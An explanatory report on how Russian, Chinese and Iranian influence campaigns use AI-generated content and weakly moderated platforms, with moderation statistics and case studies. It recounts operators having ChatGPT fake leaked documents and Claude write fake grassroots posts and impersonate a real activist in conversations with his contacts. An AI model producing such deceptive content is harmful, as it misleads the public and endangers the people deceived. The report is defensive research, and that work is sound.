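# How state influence campaigns use AI-generated content on weakly moderated platforms

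## Influence operations and weakly moderated platforms

An influence operation is an organised attempt to sway opinion while hiding who is behind it. *How Unmoderated Platforms Became the Frontline for Russian Propaganda* (Bradshaw, DiResta and Giles, 2022) traces Soviet campaigns in newspapers, radio and television back to the 1930s. Online, the person or team running the accounts (the operator) usually works through personas, invented identities that pass for ordinary citizens, journalists or researchers. After Russia interfered in the 2016 US presidential election, researchers and company investigators concentrated on Facebook and Twitter (now X). Campaigns still post there, but they also use weakly moderated platforms, which remove little deceptive activity because they lack the capacity or do not want to. Telegram channels, art-sharing sites and small volunteer-run servers can all fit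 that description, and generative AI has reduced the work of writing and translating posts for each additional one.

### Influence operations and their neighbours

Definitions of influence operations generally include concealment but differ on how strictly they require it. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) requires that operators hide their identity or their intentions, while Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) says only that they "typically" conceal their part. Much of the recent evidence comes from these two companies, which sell AI models (ChatGPT and Claude) and publish accounts of the campaigns they catch using those models.

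Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that operators set up a Russian front organisation in Latin America, the Social Research Center, which claimed to study the region's Indian diaspora. They ran it through a fabricated identity and recruited local people, who apparently did their research in good faith without knowing whom they worked for. Meanwhile, the operators used ChatGPT to fake leaked documents, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation.

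Open state media differ from influence operations because they don't conceal their source. When Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the Russian state broadcaster RT was putting out programmes in six languages, and its state funding was public knowledge. Such content may be as false as anything a fake account posts, but viewers can discount it because they know where it comes from. It becomes part of an influence operation when someone hides its source. Malaysia Pulse, a fake news site that Anthropic traced to a platform sold by an Istanbul technology company, did this by republishing articles from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua and Russia's Sputnik as independent Malaysian reporting.

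A Kenyan minister who takes credit under his own name for stopping an electricity price rise is campaigning, and so are party members who openly repeat the claim. Anthropic found a covert version, in which one person had Claude write batches of exactly 50 posts praising the energy minister, Opiyo Wandayi, for halting the increase, and told it to make them look like spontaneous comments. This was an influence operation by the definition above, but Anthropic found no government involvement, so it was not a state campaign.

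The same person used the same template for spam, advertising Kenyan shops. Spammers also run fake accounts in bulk, but they want money and care little what the audience believes. Jacob Wallis of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute describes an example in a 2022 Carnegie Endowment collection on investigating influence operations. During Australia's 2019 federal election, people in Albania, Kosovo and North Macedonia ran large Facebook pages full of nationalist and often Islamophobic posts. The pages sent readers to websites that earned advertising revenue. From the outside, they would have been hard to tell from a foreign political operation because only the motive differed.

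### What moderation consists of

Moderation begins with rules about what people may post and who may hold an account. Most services rely on users to report violations. Software checks posts as they arrive, for instance against lists of banned links or against perceptual hashes, short codes that let a program recognise a known image after small changes. People review the doubtful cases and hear appeals. The larger companies also employ investigators who look for groups of accounts under common control.

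Operators can use a platform's reporting system and automatic penalties against their opponents. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement who wrote about such a campaign against Hui Bo, a critic of the Chinese government on X. According to the user, operators posted abuse under Hui's tweets, provoked Hui into arguing back and then filed thousands of reports against the replies. OpenAI could not confirm that anyone had sent the reports, though X had restricted Hui's account by late November 2025. Platforms that rely on user reports and automatic penalties are more vulnerable to this tactic when they have few people to check them.

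Finding a coordinated network requires comparing accounts as well as reviewing individual posts, because most posts in an influence operation break no rule. In a Russian case from the same OpenAI publication, one prompt produced seven short comments, and six different X accounts posted six of them. Each comment looked like an ordinary political remark on its own, and X's reviewers could not have seen the prompt that connected the accounts.

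Wallis's own work gives an idea of the effort these investigations take. In August 2019 Twitter released data on 940 accounts it had linked to the Chinese state. The data included 3.6 million tweets and took up more than 125 gigabytes. Three people with different skills (statistics, online investigation, open-source intelligence) alternated between data mining and close reading. They found accounts that had once advertised Indonesian IT support or adult entertainment and had then switched, together, to posting in Chinese about the Hong Kong protests. The profiles gave locations all over the world, but the posting hours matched the working day in Beijing. Twitter also disclosed something outsiders could not have found out, that some of the accounts had connected from unblocked addresses in mainland China, where the government blocks the site for nearly everyone.

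That team started from a list of accounts Twitter had already identified, so it did only part of the total work. A platform working alone needs records of log-ins and account creation, someone able to search them, and a reason to start looking. A volunteer who answers every user report within the hour may therefore moderate posts well and still never notice a network. The platform also needs to be careful. Dean Jackson and Victoria Smith, who introduce the Carnegie collection, warn that a wrong attribution can silence authentic people and push governments towards sanctions against a state that did nothing.

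### Four kinds of venue

Alt-tech platforms such as Gab and Gettr present themselves as less restrictive alternatives to the large social networks. They attract users with light moderation, and removing more content would make them less appealing. An influence operator who posts there runs little risk of having posts or accounts removed.

Messaging services become publishing platforms when they add public channels, where an owner can broadcast to any number of subscribers. Telegram is the main example. Bradshaw and colleagues described it in 2022 as openly committed to minimal moderation, with no attempt to identify or label Russian propaganda channels. They also noted that users could forward posts from channel to channel without limit. One investigation they cite found more than 80 channels named after Ukrainian municipalities that mixed local war news with Russian government narratives.

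Moderation on volunteer-run and federated networks suffers mostly from a lack of staff. The fediverse consists of independently run social servers, many of them using Mastodon software, that exchange posts through the ActivityPub protocol. A server's administrator can delete its accounts and refuse posts from other servers, but cannot remove accounts hosted elsewhere. Bluesky is a partial case because a company runs it and employs moderators, but its AT Protocol lets people host their accounts on independent servers that the company does not control.

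The remaining kind is hobby and blogging sites that play a small part in political debate. OpenAI found memes attacking Sanae Takaichi, now Japan's prime minister, on the illustration-sharing site Pixiv and on Google's blog host, Blogspot. Moderators of an illustration site are much more likely to watch for stolen art and illegal images than for foreign propaganda about a Japanese politician.

When influence operators own a website, they also moderate it. The Russian campaign that OpenAI exposed in August 2026 centred on the International Burke Institute, a supposed think tank with its own site and an index of national "sovereignty" that flattered Russia. OpenAI's investigators sampled 36 articles attributed to the institute's experts and found that 34 were copies of work published elsewhere. OpenAI could ban the ChatGPT accounts that promoted the site, but it had no power over the site itself.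 After the exposure, the Council on Foreign Relations noted in *The influence operation that ran on borrowed reputations* that the institute was still online and publishing. In such cases outsiders can only turn to the hosting and domain name providers or the courts, or ask platforms to block the links.

### Unwilling and unable

Bradshaw and colleagues wrote of a future "in which not all platforms can or will moderate". A platform that cannot moderate looks the same from outside as one that will not, because the propaganda stays up in both cases, but the two problems call for different remedies.

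A service that is unable to moderate needs money, staff, software, lists of known propaganda images, and warnings from larger companies about accounts to examine, and it will probably use them. Sending the same warnings to a service that is unwilling to moderate achieves nothing. In August 2022, Meta took down a network of Instagram accounts that faked public support for the invasion of Ukraine. The organisers had coordinated on Cyber Front Z, a Telegram channel with over 100,000 subscribers, which Telegram left up.

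Telegram did act in particular cases, sometimes under government pressure. It removed Islamic State accounts in 2019 and two anti-vaccine groups that advocated violence in 2021, and it blocked RT's channels in the European Union after pressure from the EU. Its founder, Pavel Durov, defended the general policy of light moderation on principle, arguing in 2021 that conspiracy theories grow stronger each time moderators delete them. Bradshaw and colleagues proposed changes that Telegram could make without giving up this principle, such as labeling state-run channels and limiting forwarding.

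The four kinds of venue match this division only roughly. Alt-tech platforms are unwilling by design, and most volunteer-run servers are unable. A hobby site may never have considered the question, in which case one well-documented warning could be enough. Some services are both unwilling and unable. For example, an alt-tech company with a handful of employees would struggle to investigate a network even if its owners changed their minds.

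### The Breakout Scale

To judge whether anyone outside a campaign notices it, regardless of where it posts, investigators mostly use a scale that Ben Nimmo proposed in 2020 in Brookings' *The Breakout Scale*. It ranks operations by how far they spread from where they started, using evidence that outsiders can observe and check while the operation is still running.

| Category | How far the operation has spread |
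|---|---|
| One | One community on one platform |
| Two | One community on several platforms, or several communities on one platform |
| Three | Several communities on several platforms |
| Four | Beyond social media, into mainstream media |
| Five | To celebrities, political candidates or other prominent people, who amplify it |
| Six | To a policy response or other concrete action; a call for violence also qualifies |

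Anthropic rated the influence operations in its 2026 publication from One to Four. The Kenyan posts about electricity prices got a One. A French advertising agency's network of about 70 invented news sites, with matching X accounts, got a Two because there was no evidence that its articles had spread beyond the network. A Russian-run operation in the Central African Republic, which broadcast daily on a local radio station and reached local news outlets, got a Four. OpenAI rated the Burke Institute at the low end of Three.

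For campaigns on small platforms, the step from a rating of Two to Three matters most. An operation with accounts on 200 sites stays at Two if only its own accounts read the posts, because adding platforms does not raise the rating unless the posts reach new communities.

Investigators do not always draw the line between a Two and a Three in the same place. Anthropic gave a Three to a Bangladeshi network whose fabricated news videos appeared on several channels across Facebook, YouTube and TikTok, although it found no evidence that they had reached anyone beyond those channels. The French network was in a similar situation and was rated Two. Follower counts can also mislead. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* describes an X account called Focus Lens News that had 17,000 followers, but the account dated from 2014, had started under another name and had been silent for almost a decade,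 which is typical of hijacked accounts. OpenAI rated that operation at the low end of Two.

*Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* argues that the scale fits campaigns that seek virality but misses those that work by building relationships. In one of Anthropic's own cases, people linked to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, an exiled opposition group, had Claude study roughly 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist, imitate his style and hold live conversations with his contacts. As far as Anthropic knows, the contacts were unaware of the impersonation. The operation rates a Two, but the danger to any contact inside Iran who confided in the false activist doesn't depend on the number of platforms involved.

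Nimmo claimed only to compare the "probable impact" of operations. *Maps Without Destinations* (2026), by the French business school think tank SKEMA Publika, defines an effect as a change in what people do, measured against what they would probably have done without the campaign. A Category Four rating records that a radio station carried the story, but the scale does not measure whether any listener changed an opinion or a vote because of it.

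## Why state campaigns post on weakly moderated platforms

An operation that stays on one small platform can rate no higher than a Two on the Breakout Scale, yet Russian, Chinese and Iranian operators have all kept accounts on such platforms. Investigators have suggested four motives. Accounts last longer where few moderators look for them. Users of a niche platform may already share the campaign's grievances. State broadcasters that lose their Facebook or YouTube accounts need somewhere else to publish. Whatever operators post on a lax platform also stays up for others to copy. Most campaigns probably had more than one motive, and operators seldom put their reasons in writing.

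### Accounts that last

Planning papers from the Social Design Agency, a Moscow public relations company, are a rare exception. The agency helped run Doppelganger, a campaign that copied the websites of The Washington Post, Fox News and other outlets, filled the copies with pro-Russian articles and used fake profiles to send readers to them. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Affidavit in Support of Seizure Warrant* (2024), an FBI agent traces the campaign to the Russian presidential administration.

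The agency's staff also proposed a "Guerrilla Media Campaign" in the United States, to run on Facebook, Twitter, YouTube and Truth Social, the network that Donald Trump founded. They wanted multiple "perishable" accounts, mainly for writing comments, on every platform except Truth Social. The emptywheel blog post *Discerning Russian Trolls Appreciate Truth Social’s Treatment of Fake Accounts* takes this to mean that the planners expected their Truth Social accounts to survive, which is a reasonable inference. Another plan in the same set of documents, for reaching Ukrainians on Facebook and Twitter, set aside at least four months for building a following before any pro-Russian post, so an operator who lost such an account would also lose months of work.

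One group of Russian accounts survived on right-wing American platforms despite three public exposures between 2020 and 2022. The fullest study of them is *Bad Reputation*, by the social media analysis company Graphika and the Stanford Internet Observatory. It came out on 13 December 2022, two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, so it describes how such operations worked before generative AI was widely used. The operators wrote their own material, copied it, or found real people to write it.

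The group first became publicly known in October 2020, when Reuters and Graphika exposed the Newsroom for American and European Based Citizens (NAEBC), a website that posed as a small right-wing news outlet in Europe. Graphika's *Step into My Parler* describes five invented editors who promoted the site, chiefly on Gab and on Parler, another social network popular with right-wing users. Three of the editors' portraits apparently came from an early kind of AI image generator. Facebook, Twitter and LinkedIn acted against the operation, but Parler and Gab did not. Within hours of Reuters writing to the site's editors, the personas began deleting the newsroom's name from their profiles, but the newsroom's own accounts kept posting.

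Graphika's *Posing as Patriots* (2021) reported that the same people seemed to be active on the pro-Trump forum patriots.win, where a new set of accounts had begun posting on 5 November 2020, two days after the presidential election. These accounts and the known NAEBC accounts on Gab and Parler posted the same unique content within minutes of each other, sometimes within seconds. Either set sometimes posted first, so it was unlikely that a stranger was simply copying. Graphika had only medium confidence in the link. Menn (2021) reported for Reuters that, according to the research group Advance Democracy, the Gab accounts had gained followers since their exposure, but Reuters could not confirm this.

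*Bad Reputation* covers 35 accounts on Gab, Gettr, Parler and Truth Social, which the researchers identified by working outwards from those already known. According to The Record's *Russian trolls found manipulating audiences on Trump’s Truth Social, new research finds*, earlier work had tied five Gab accounts to NAEBC, and the team found 14 more that posted in almost the same patterns, promoted the same content and had closely matching networks. These accounts and ten on Gettr formed the core of the network. The writers misused "a" and "the", as Russian speakers often do, and one account posted a screenshot showing Twitter's translation prompt in Russian. Posts also linked to the Foundation to Battle Injustice, which says it was founded with help from Yevgeny Prigozhin, the financier behind the Internet Research Agency, a Russian troll farm that US prosecutors indicted in 2018 for interfering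 in the 2016 election.

None of these clues would prove much alone, and bad grammar is easy to fake, but together they gave the researchers high confidence that the accounts belonged to the people behind NAEBC. The link to the Internet Research Agency relies on Meta, which had connected NAEBC to individuals associated with the agency's past activity. US law enforcement reportedly agreed.

The personas posed as members of the communities they wanted to influence. One Gab account called itself a "war room" for Kari Lake, the Republican candidate for governor of Arizona, and claimed after she lost that the election had been rigged. Others posted cartoons mocking John Fetterman, a Democratic Senate candidate who had recently had a stroke. The most successful were "fan pages" for the musician Kid Rock, a Trump supporter, according to the study quoted in Louder's *Russian trolls have been using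 bogus Kid Rock social media profiles*.

In June 2022 Donald Trump Jr. shared a screenshot of a post from a fake Kid Rock account on Gettr with his 6.1 million Instagram followers, adding the caption "yup". The post called domestic oil "the new ivermectin", implying that the authorities were withholding it because it would end the crisis. (Ivermectin is a drug that many on the American right wrongly believed cured COVID-19.) That October, the same account's posts attacking the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky, spread widely on Facebook, Instagram and Twitter, according to CyberScoop's *Russian disinformation rampant on far-right social media platforms*. Hearing (2022), in *Russian trolls duped Donald Trump Jr. with a fake Kid Rock account*, notes that the FBI had flagged an identical account on Gab in 2020 as the work of the Internet Research Agency.

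The personas usually reached few people. The study counted about 33,000 unique followers, a figure that Hearing gives for Truth Social, Gab and Gettr together and CyberScoop gives for Gab alone. The followers overlapped heavily, and Graphika's director of investigations, Tyler Williams, said the accounts "mostly scream into an echo chamber". The researchers also thought the operators were deliberately exploiting American fears of Russian interference, so being caught was not necessarily a failure for them.

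Gab's founder, Andrew Torba, responded that the company would have investigated if law enforcement had informed it. Graphika had by then named Gab in two public reports, so its moderators could have looked for the accounts without the FBI's help. Gettr's chief executive called its moderation "robust and proactive" and said it had removed all of RT's accounts earlier that year. Both replies fit the researchers' explanation, an apparent lack of enforcement against covert foreign accounts. RT, a state broadcaster, used its own name, so its accounts were much easier to find than a fake fan page.

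### An audience that already agrees

These operators could also find the people they wanted to reach on Gab, Parler and Gettr. Parler and Gettr cater to a broad right-wing public, while Gab's users lean towards open white Christian nationalism, according to the Stanford Internet Observatory's *New report analyzes dynamics on alt-platform Gab*. On Gettr, the Observatory found far-right users from the United States and Brazil whom larger platforms had removed. The NAEBC operators clearly knew this and gave one of their invented editors a Parler biography that read "Permanently banned on Twitter and Facebook", which would appeal to people with the same complaint.

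The same people apparently ran a left-wing counterpart, PeaceData, at the same time. It targeted supporters of Bernie Sanders and worked mainly on Facebook and Twitter. The operators seem to have put each outlet where its intended readers already were. If they had cared only about avoiding moderators, they would have put both on lax platforms.

NAEBC gained far more followers on Parler than on Twitter. Its main Twitter account had 191 followers in late August 2020, while its Parler accounts gained 14,000 in little more than a month. The Parler figure overstates interest in the operation, though, because those accounts followed 22,000 others, and people in tightly knit partisan groups often follow back as a courtesy.

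The fake editors also recruited writers on these platforms. They approached bloggers on Gab and Parler and offered to publish their work. At least three real people wrote for the site, apparently without knowing who ran it. Two were established right-wing bloggers who wrote mostly about race, and the third was a novice who was delighted to have a first article published. In emails that Reuters saw, an editor chose a writer's next subject and laid out the four main arguments.

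Operators who misjudge a platform's audience gain nothing from posting there. Spamouflage, a long-running Chinese influence operation, opened at least 114 accounts on Gab. In *Spamou-Gabbing*, Eib and Conlon found more than 5,000 posts from these accounts. The posts received no likes, and the only replies came from other accounts in the network. Almost half of the posts attacked Safeguard Defenders, a Spanish human rights group that had written about secret Chinese police stations abroad. Others defended China's record in Xinjiang or criticized the environmental damage from rare-earth mining, and some were in Mandarin. Little of this matched what American Gab users were angry about. Some posts did, such as those about electoral fraud, but their wording was often wrong. Multiple accounts declared, for example, that there had "never been a peaceful transition of power in the United States".

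### A new home for banned broadcasters

Openly state-run media went to the same platforms for a more practical reason, because they were being blocked elsewhere. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the European Union imposed sanctions on RT and YouTube blocked Russian state channels worldwide. But the watchdog Media Matters then found that some of RT's accounts on alternative platforms were much older than the bans.

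| Platform | When RT opened its account | What happened after the invasion |
|---|---|---|
| Parler | November 2020, days after the US election | RT kept posting a plain feed of its web articles |
| Gab | February 2021 | Torba refused to ban RT and recommended its account to users |
| Rumble (video) | Before YouTube's ban | RT began streaming its news broadcast there |
| Odysee (video) | After the sanctions | RT moved several channels there, including German and Spanish ones |
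| Gettr | Before the invasion | Gettr banned RT's German account on 3 March and its English one on 11 March |

Rumble mattered most to RT. RT's two channels there had mostly reposted clips from YouTube and from its own video agency, but after YouTube blocked RT, it embedded its Rumble stream in its own website. The stream drew over 700,000 views, making it one of Rumble's ten most viewed videos of the month. RT's English account on Gettr had never reached 900 followers, so RT lost very little when Gettr banned it.

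Scholtens's *Russian Disinformation Profits from Changing Social Media Landscape* describes the change as a move from mass audiences on large platforms to sympathetic ones on small platforms. RT also turned to covert operations. In an indictment, the U.S. Department of Justice quotes RT's editor-in-chief as saying that, after being "banished everywhere", the broadcaster had built "an entire empire of covert projects". Prosecutors identified a US company as one of these projects. So the bans pushed some of RT's effort onto weakly moderated platforms and some into covert projects, and it is hard to know how much went to each.

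Iran's English-language channel, Press TV, had more trouble. Facebook deleted its page with nearly four million followers in a round of removals that began in 2020, and its replacement had only 29,000 in early 2025. YouTube deleted the channel in 2013 and again in 2020. Simin Kargar's *Iran’s Press TV in the foreign influence wilderness* (DFRLab, 2025) recounts how Press TV turned to Rumble and Telegram, and briefly to Odysee, from early 2022. It advertised its Telegram channels in its videos and on X, and by early 2025 the main one had 43,000 subscribers.

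The Iranian state broadcaster also built a video site, Urmedium, where no American company could delete its videos. Only 97 of the site's nearly 70,000 videos had more than a thousand views. Press TV reached a far larger audience on Rumble, which is probably why broadcasters banned from major platforms prefer a weakly moderated platform to their own website. On YouTube, Press TV ran some programmes without its logo. One, hosted by the former British member of parliament George Galloway, had 700,000 views and no state media label.

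### Material kept where others can find it

Posting on Gab or an obscure writing site can be useful to operators even when few people read them there, because several copies of an article are harder to remove than one. Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, INSS (2025), says that networks linked to Iran, such as a Hausa-language channel aimed at Nigeria, publish on many services, from Telegram to YouTube, so that they can continue on the others if one shuts them down.

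Copying also helps material spread. The Alliance for Securing Democracy's *New Information Laundromat tool used to analyze how RT.com skirts sanctions* tested search engines for RT articles and found originals or reposts on Gab, Telegram, Rumble, Substack and Pinterest. A reader who finds an RT article on one of these sites may not notice where it came from. *Bad Reputation* found that a Kid Rock page had copied a passage about secret biological laboratories in Ukraine from RT by hand, word for word.

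Eib and Conlon found long political essays by Spamouflage on Wattpad and other sites where teenagers publish fan fiction. The same essays later appeared on Gab. One went up on Wattpad in October 2022, and an account with the same user name posted it to Gab three months later. Nobody outside the network seems to have picked it up. Trump Jr.'s screenshot shows what operators may hope for, but a single success does not prove that they planned it. Even if nobody shares them, posts on a site that rarely deletes anything are an easy backup.

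### Choice or displacement

Many journalists saw the move to small platforms as a retreat. Timberg wrote in *Parler and Gab, two conservative social media sites, keep alleged Russian disinformation* (Washington Post, 2020) that a campaign removed from three mainstream platforms had "moved" to Parler and Gab. Axios wrote in *Russia eyes far-right U.S. social media networks* (2020) that the shift might be a sign that the methods used in 2016 were bringing "declining returns", since 99% of Americans had never heard of the new platforms. On this view, operators go to small platforms because the large ones have removed them, and better enforcement has worked.

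The dates only partly support this. NAEBC's operators opened or activated their first Gab and Parler accounts between 14 and 27 July 2020, the same two weeks as their Twitter accounts. Graphika concluded that Gab and Parler supplemented Twitter rather than replaced it. PeaceData still had its Facebook page at the time. In the week of 24 August, the operators opened four more accounts on Parler and two more on Gab, but none on Twitter. Around then, the FBI was warning the large platforms, and Twitter and LinkedIn were starting to remove accounts. The operators had chosen Gab and Parler in July, and they relied on them more in August, when they were losing the alternatives.

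Small audiences are a stronger objection. If a campaign wants to change how a country votes, 33,000 followers who mostly follow each other are a poor place to start. The Social Design Agency's planners knew this, and for a project named "Good Old USA" they chose Facebook, Instagram, YouTube, Twitter and Reddit. In another document, a planner described Twitter as the only mass platform in the United States that Russia could use, because Meta worked with the National Security Agency. Truth Social was only an addition in these plans. Adding a smaller platform is easier to justify now that AI has made content for it cheaper to produce.

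Recent counts also show more activity on the large platforms. The EU's diplomatic service, EEAS (2026), recorded about 43,000 pieces of content from foreign manipulation campaigns in 2025, 88% of them on X. Polskie Radio's *Social network X is the main channel of disinformation against the EU* (2026) reports that Telegram had 3% and Facebook 2%. EEAS attributes X's share partly to easier access to data, as well as to the networks of fake accounts there and the ease of creating such accounts. It also warns that its sample is not representative. Counting posts gives the most weight to operations that post in bulk where researchers can collect the posts. The EEAS figures show that state campaigns still use the large platforms, but are a weak guide to how much happens on Gab or in Telegram channels.

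X is also not a clear example of a strict platform. After Elon Musk bought it, the company relaxed its rules and dropped its labels for state media, and Press TV's following there grew by 114,000, about 40%, to nearly 386,000. One would expect this growth if strict moderation had displaced the broadcaster and it wanted to return. Yet Press TV kept sending its X followers to Telegram, where it had about a ninth as many subscribers. It had already lost four million followers through one company's decision and may have wanted a backup. The war in Gaza complicates the comparison, because Press TV's Telegram audience jumped after the Hamas attack of October 2023 and after Iran's missile attacks on Israel in 2024, regardless of what the platforms did.

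Better evidence would start with complete dates for when an operator opened accounts on each platform, when each platform removed them, and when large platforms blocked sign-ups. Facebook reportedly blocked one attempt to create a NAEBC account, but outsiders learn of such attempts only if the company discloses them. If accounts on Gab appear within days of removals elsewhere, displacement is the likelier explanation. If they appear while the old accounts are still running, the operator chose Gab. RT's table shows both patterns, since RT opened its Parler and Gab accounts long before any ban and its Odysee account only afterwards.

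The content of the posts also suggests why operators chose a platform. Operators write for a platform's users when they want to reach them, as the Kid Rock pages did, but paste in existing material when they only need storage, as RT did on Parler. Eib and Conlon could not determine whether Spamouflage was trying to reach new American voters or to escape automated detection on larger platforms. The attack on Safeguard Defenders ran on Gab and Twitter at the same time, so at least that part of the campaign had not left Twitter.

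The best way to learn why operators use a lax platform would be to see what they do when it starts enforcing its rules. Those who came for the audience would open new accounts, while those who came for safety would go elsewhere. This may have happened on a small scale at Gettr. Eib and Conlon found no Spamouflage accounts there and suspected, with low confidence, that Gettr was removing them aggressively because its reported owner, the exiled Chinese businessman Guo Wengui, was one of the operation's frequent targets.

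## How much moderation small platforms have

A platform has to find a campaign's accounts before it can remove them, as Gettr may have done with Spamouflage's, but on many small platforms nobody has time to look. Outsiders often can't tell how many moderators a platform has, because EU law requires only the largest services to publish details of their moderation teams. The best figures for smaller platforms come from a yearly survey of volunteer moderators and from Bluesky's own reports.

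### Volunteer-run servers

Independent Federated Trust and Safety (IFTAS), an American non-profit that supports moderators in the fediverse, published its *2025 Social Web Trust & Safety Needs Assessment Report* in January 2026. The survey covers 184 services that use the ActivityPub protocol, about a third of them Mastodon servers. Together they host 7,043,703 accounts, roughly 42% of all known ActivityPub accounts, and have 290 moderators, fewer than two per service. They have one moderator for every 3,500 active accounts. A year earlier, IFTAS counted one for every 1,200.

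Moderation may have worsened less than these two numbers suggest. IFTAS offers three explanations: moderators may have quit, accounts may have multiplied, or services of a different size may have answered the survey. The last could account for much of the change, because a single very large server with a small team would shift the average. The share of moderators who were new to the work also fell, from 18.4% to 8.6%, perhaps because fewer people are volunteering or because the group of respondents changed. Comparing only the servers that answered in both years would show how much of the change came from differences in who responded.

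The average also fits few servers. Nearly half of the respondents (47%) host fewer than 100 accounts, and 76% host 10,000 or fewer. Someone who runs a server for 60 friends has a far better ratio than one to 3,500 and little need to monitor them overnight. But posts also arrive from other servers at all hours, and only 16.8% of the services have moderators on duty around the clock. Twenty-nine respondents were administrator, moderator and community manager at once and also handled the legal work.

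About 60% of the services ask for donations or other support, but only 8% pay their moderators, usually from leftover donations. The services that disclosed their finances raise a combined $13,933 a month and have fixed costs of $21,402, and their administrators presumably cover the $7,469 shortfall. One in five moderators reports trauma or burnout, a share that has not changed since 2023. IFTAS still circulates alerts about new threats, but it has only one full-time staff member left, who is unpaid.

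These moderators worry more about other problems than about influence operations. When IFTAS asked which tools they needed, they ranked spam detection first and detection of child sexual abuse material second. Disinformation detection came seventh, up three places in a year. The survey closed in September 2025, a month before a pro-Russian network arrived on fediverse servers, so the next ranking may differ.

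The survey was voluntary, and respondents could skip any question. Moderators in touch with IFTAS probably run better-organised servers than those who have never heard of it, which would make the results too favourable.

### Bluesky

Bluesky has paid moderators, but far fewer per user. In November 2024, as many new users joined after the US election, the company told Platformer, a technology newsletter, that it would quadruple its moderation team. The team then had 25 contract workers, according to *Bluesky quadruples moderation team amid user boom* (2024), so the target was about 100.

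Until August 2024, Bluesky's moderators dealt with most user reports within 40 minutes. Then many Brazilians joined, reports reached 50,000 on some days, and the team had its first backlog of the year. The company added Portuguese speakers and hired moderators through an outside contractor. Users sent in 6.48 million reports in 2024, up from 358,000 in 2023.

Bluesky users submitted 9.97 million reports in 2025. A human moderator reviews each report, according to Bluesky (2026). If 100 moderators had each worked 230 days, each would have had to review about 430 reports a day, or roughly one a minute. The real load was probably lighter, because Bluesky hired more staff in May 2025 to deal with bots and spam, and many reports concerned the same accounts.

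The number of reports per 1,000 monthly users halved between January and December. Bluesky attributes this partly to clearing the backlog and partly to the new staff. Daily reports of antisocial behaviour also fell by about 79% after it began hiding toxic replies behind an extra click. These declines are weak evidence about influence operations, because users seldom have a reason to report their posts. In 2025 Bluesky hired an analyst to look for such operations and removed 3,619 accounts that it suspected were part of them.

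### What the largest platforms disclose

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) sets special rules for very large platforms, those with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. They must report on their moderation every six months and describe their moderation teams, including which languages the teams cover. The European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online* lists the services that publish these reports, including Facebook, TikTok, X and Wikipedia. WhatsApp's channels joined the list in August 2026. Bluesky, Telegram and Gab are not on it.

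TikTok reported 3,738 moderators for the EU in the first half of 2026, about two fifths fewer than the 6,354 it reported in October 2024 (Social Media Today, 2026). X's *DSA Transparency Report* for April to September 2024 counted 1,275 people, but they handled reports from all over the world. X's ratio of moderators to users therefore depends on whether it is calculated from the platform's EU users, about 105 million, or its worldwide users, which an older Social Media Today article put at 550 million.

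| Service | Moderators | Users counted | Users per moderator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 184 fediverse services, 2025 | 290 | Active accounts, about 1 million | 3,500 |
| The same services | 290 | All hosted accounts, 7 million | 24,300 |
| TikTok in the EU, early 2026 | 3,738 | Monthly users, 189 million | 51,000 |
| X, 2024, EU users only | 1,275 | Monthly users, 105 million | 83,000 |
| Bluesky, end of 2024 | About 100 (planned) | All users, 25.9 million | 260,000 |
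| X, 2024, users worldwide | 1,275 | Monthly users, 550 million | 431,000 |

X's reports also list moderators by language, which matters for detecting foreign campaigns in smaller countries. Of the 1,275 moderators, 1,117 had English as their primary working language. X had about nine million monthly users in Poland but listed only one moderator with professional Polish, as a secondary language. It listed three for Italy, which had eight million users. *Language Disparities in Moderation Workforce Allocation by Social Media Platforms* compared six large companies and found that the smaller of them leave millions of EU users without any moderator for their national language.

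### Why the ratios compare badly

The volunteer group has the most moderators for its number of users in the table, but that doesn't make it the hardest for an influence operator to get past. A volunteer may have only an hour in the evening, while a contract moderator works full shifts. The ratios are also hard to compare because the table mixes active accounts, monthly users and everyone who ever signed up. Counting all hosted accounts instead of active ones makes the fediverse ratio seven times worse.

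Automation distorts the comparison between large and small platforms most. TikTok removed around 104 million uploads in the EU in the first half of 2026, 94.1% of them without human review. People handled the other six million or so, as well as the uploads they reviewed and allowed. A typical fediverse administrator has no similar automation. Arthur Bradley, a specialist in terrorist use of online platforms, writes in *Addressing Illegal Harms on Small and Emerging Platforms* (2025), a policy brief for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, that most federated services lack tools for handling harmful content at scale and that their moderators often review posts by hand. Moderators can also see only their own server's logs, so they know little about accounts that post from other servers.

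Services also use automated moderation for different purposes. Bluesky applied 95% of its 16.49 million content labels automatically in 2025, a share close to TikTok's figure, but 14.2 million of the labels marked adult or suggestive material. An image classifier that detects such material doesn't help against a fake journalist with an ordinary profile photo. Bluesky has separate systems for that, which look for patterns of behaviour and flagged 2.54 million possible violations in the same year. Counts of moderators per user mostly leave out this automated work.

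Moderators can save time by judging accounts instead of reading every post. Suppose an operator runs 500 accounts that each post 20 times a day. At 30 seconds per post, reading one day's 10,000 posts would take a moderator 83 hours, or more than ten full shifts. Judging the 500 accounts at two minutes each would take 17 hours. Over a week, reading every post would take 583 hours. Judging the accounts would still take 17, because moderators have to judge each one only once, unless the operator keeps opening new ones.

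However, the method that takes less work works only once somebody suspects the accounts. A large platform can search all its accounts for groups that signed up together or post in sync. A volunteer whose server hosts five of the 500 accounts has only ten minutes' work to do, but little reason to suspect that the five are connected.

### Buying fakes to test enforcement

A more direct way to judge enforcement than counting moderators is to buy fake engagement and see how much of it the platforms remove. The NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, a research centre in Riga, does this, and *Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts, 2026) describes its latest test, which ran from September to November 2025.

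The team opened four fake accounts on each of seven platforms and published 126 posts on non-political subjects. It then paid ten commercial sellers a few hundred euros for likes, comments, shares, views and followers. The sellers delivered about 100,000 of these from 30,011 different accounts. The team checked how much of the engagement was still visible after four weeks and how many of those accounts still existed after five.

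| Platform | Fake accounts removed | Fake engagement still online |
|---|---|---|
| VKontakte | 96% | 70% |
| X | 82% | 43% |
| YouTube | 55% | 56% |
| Bluesky | 55% | 100% |
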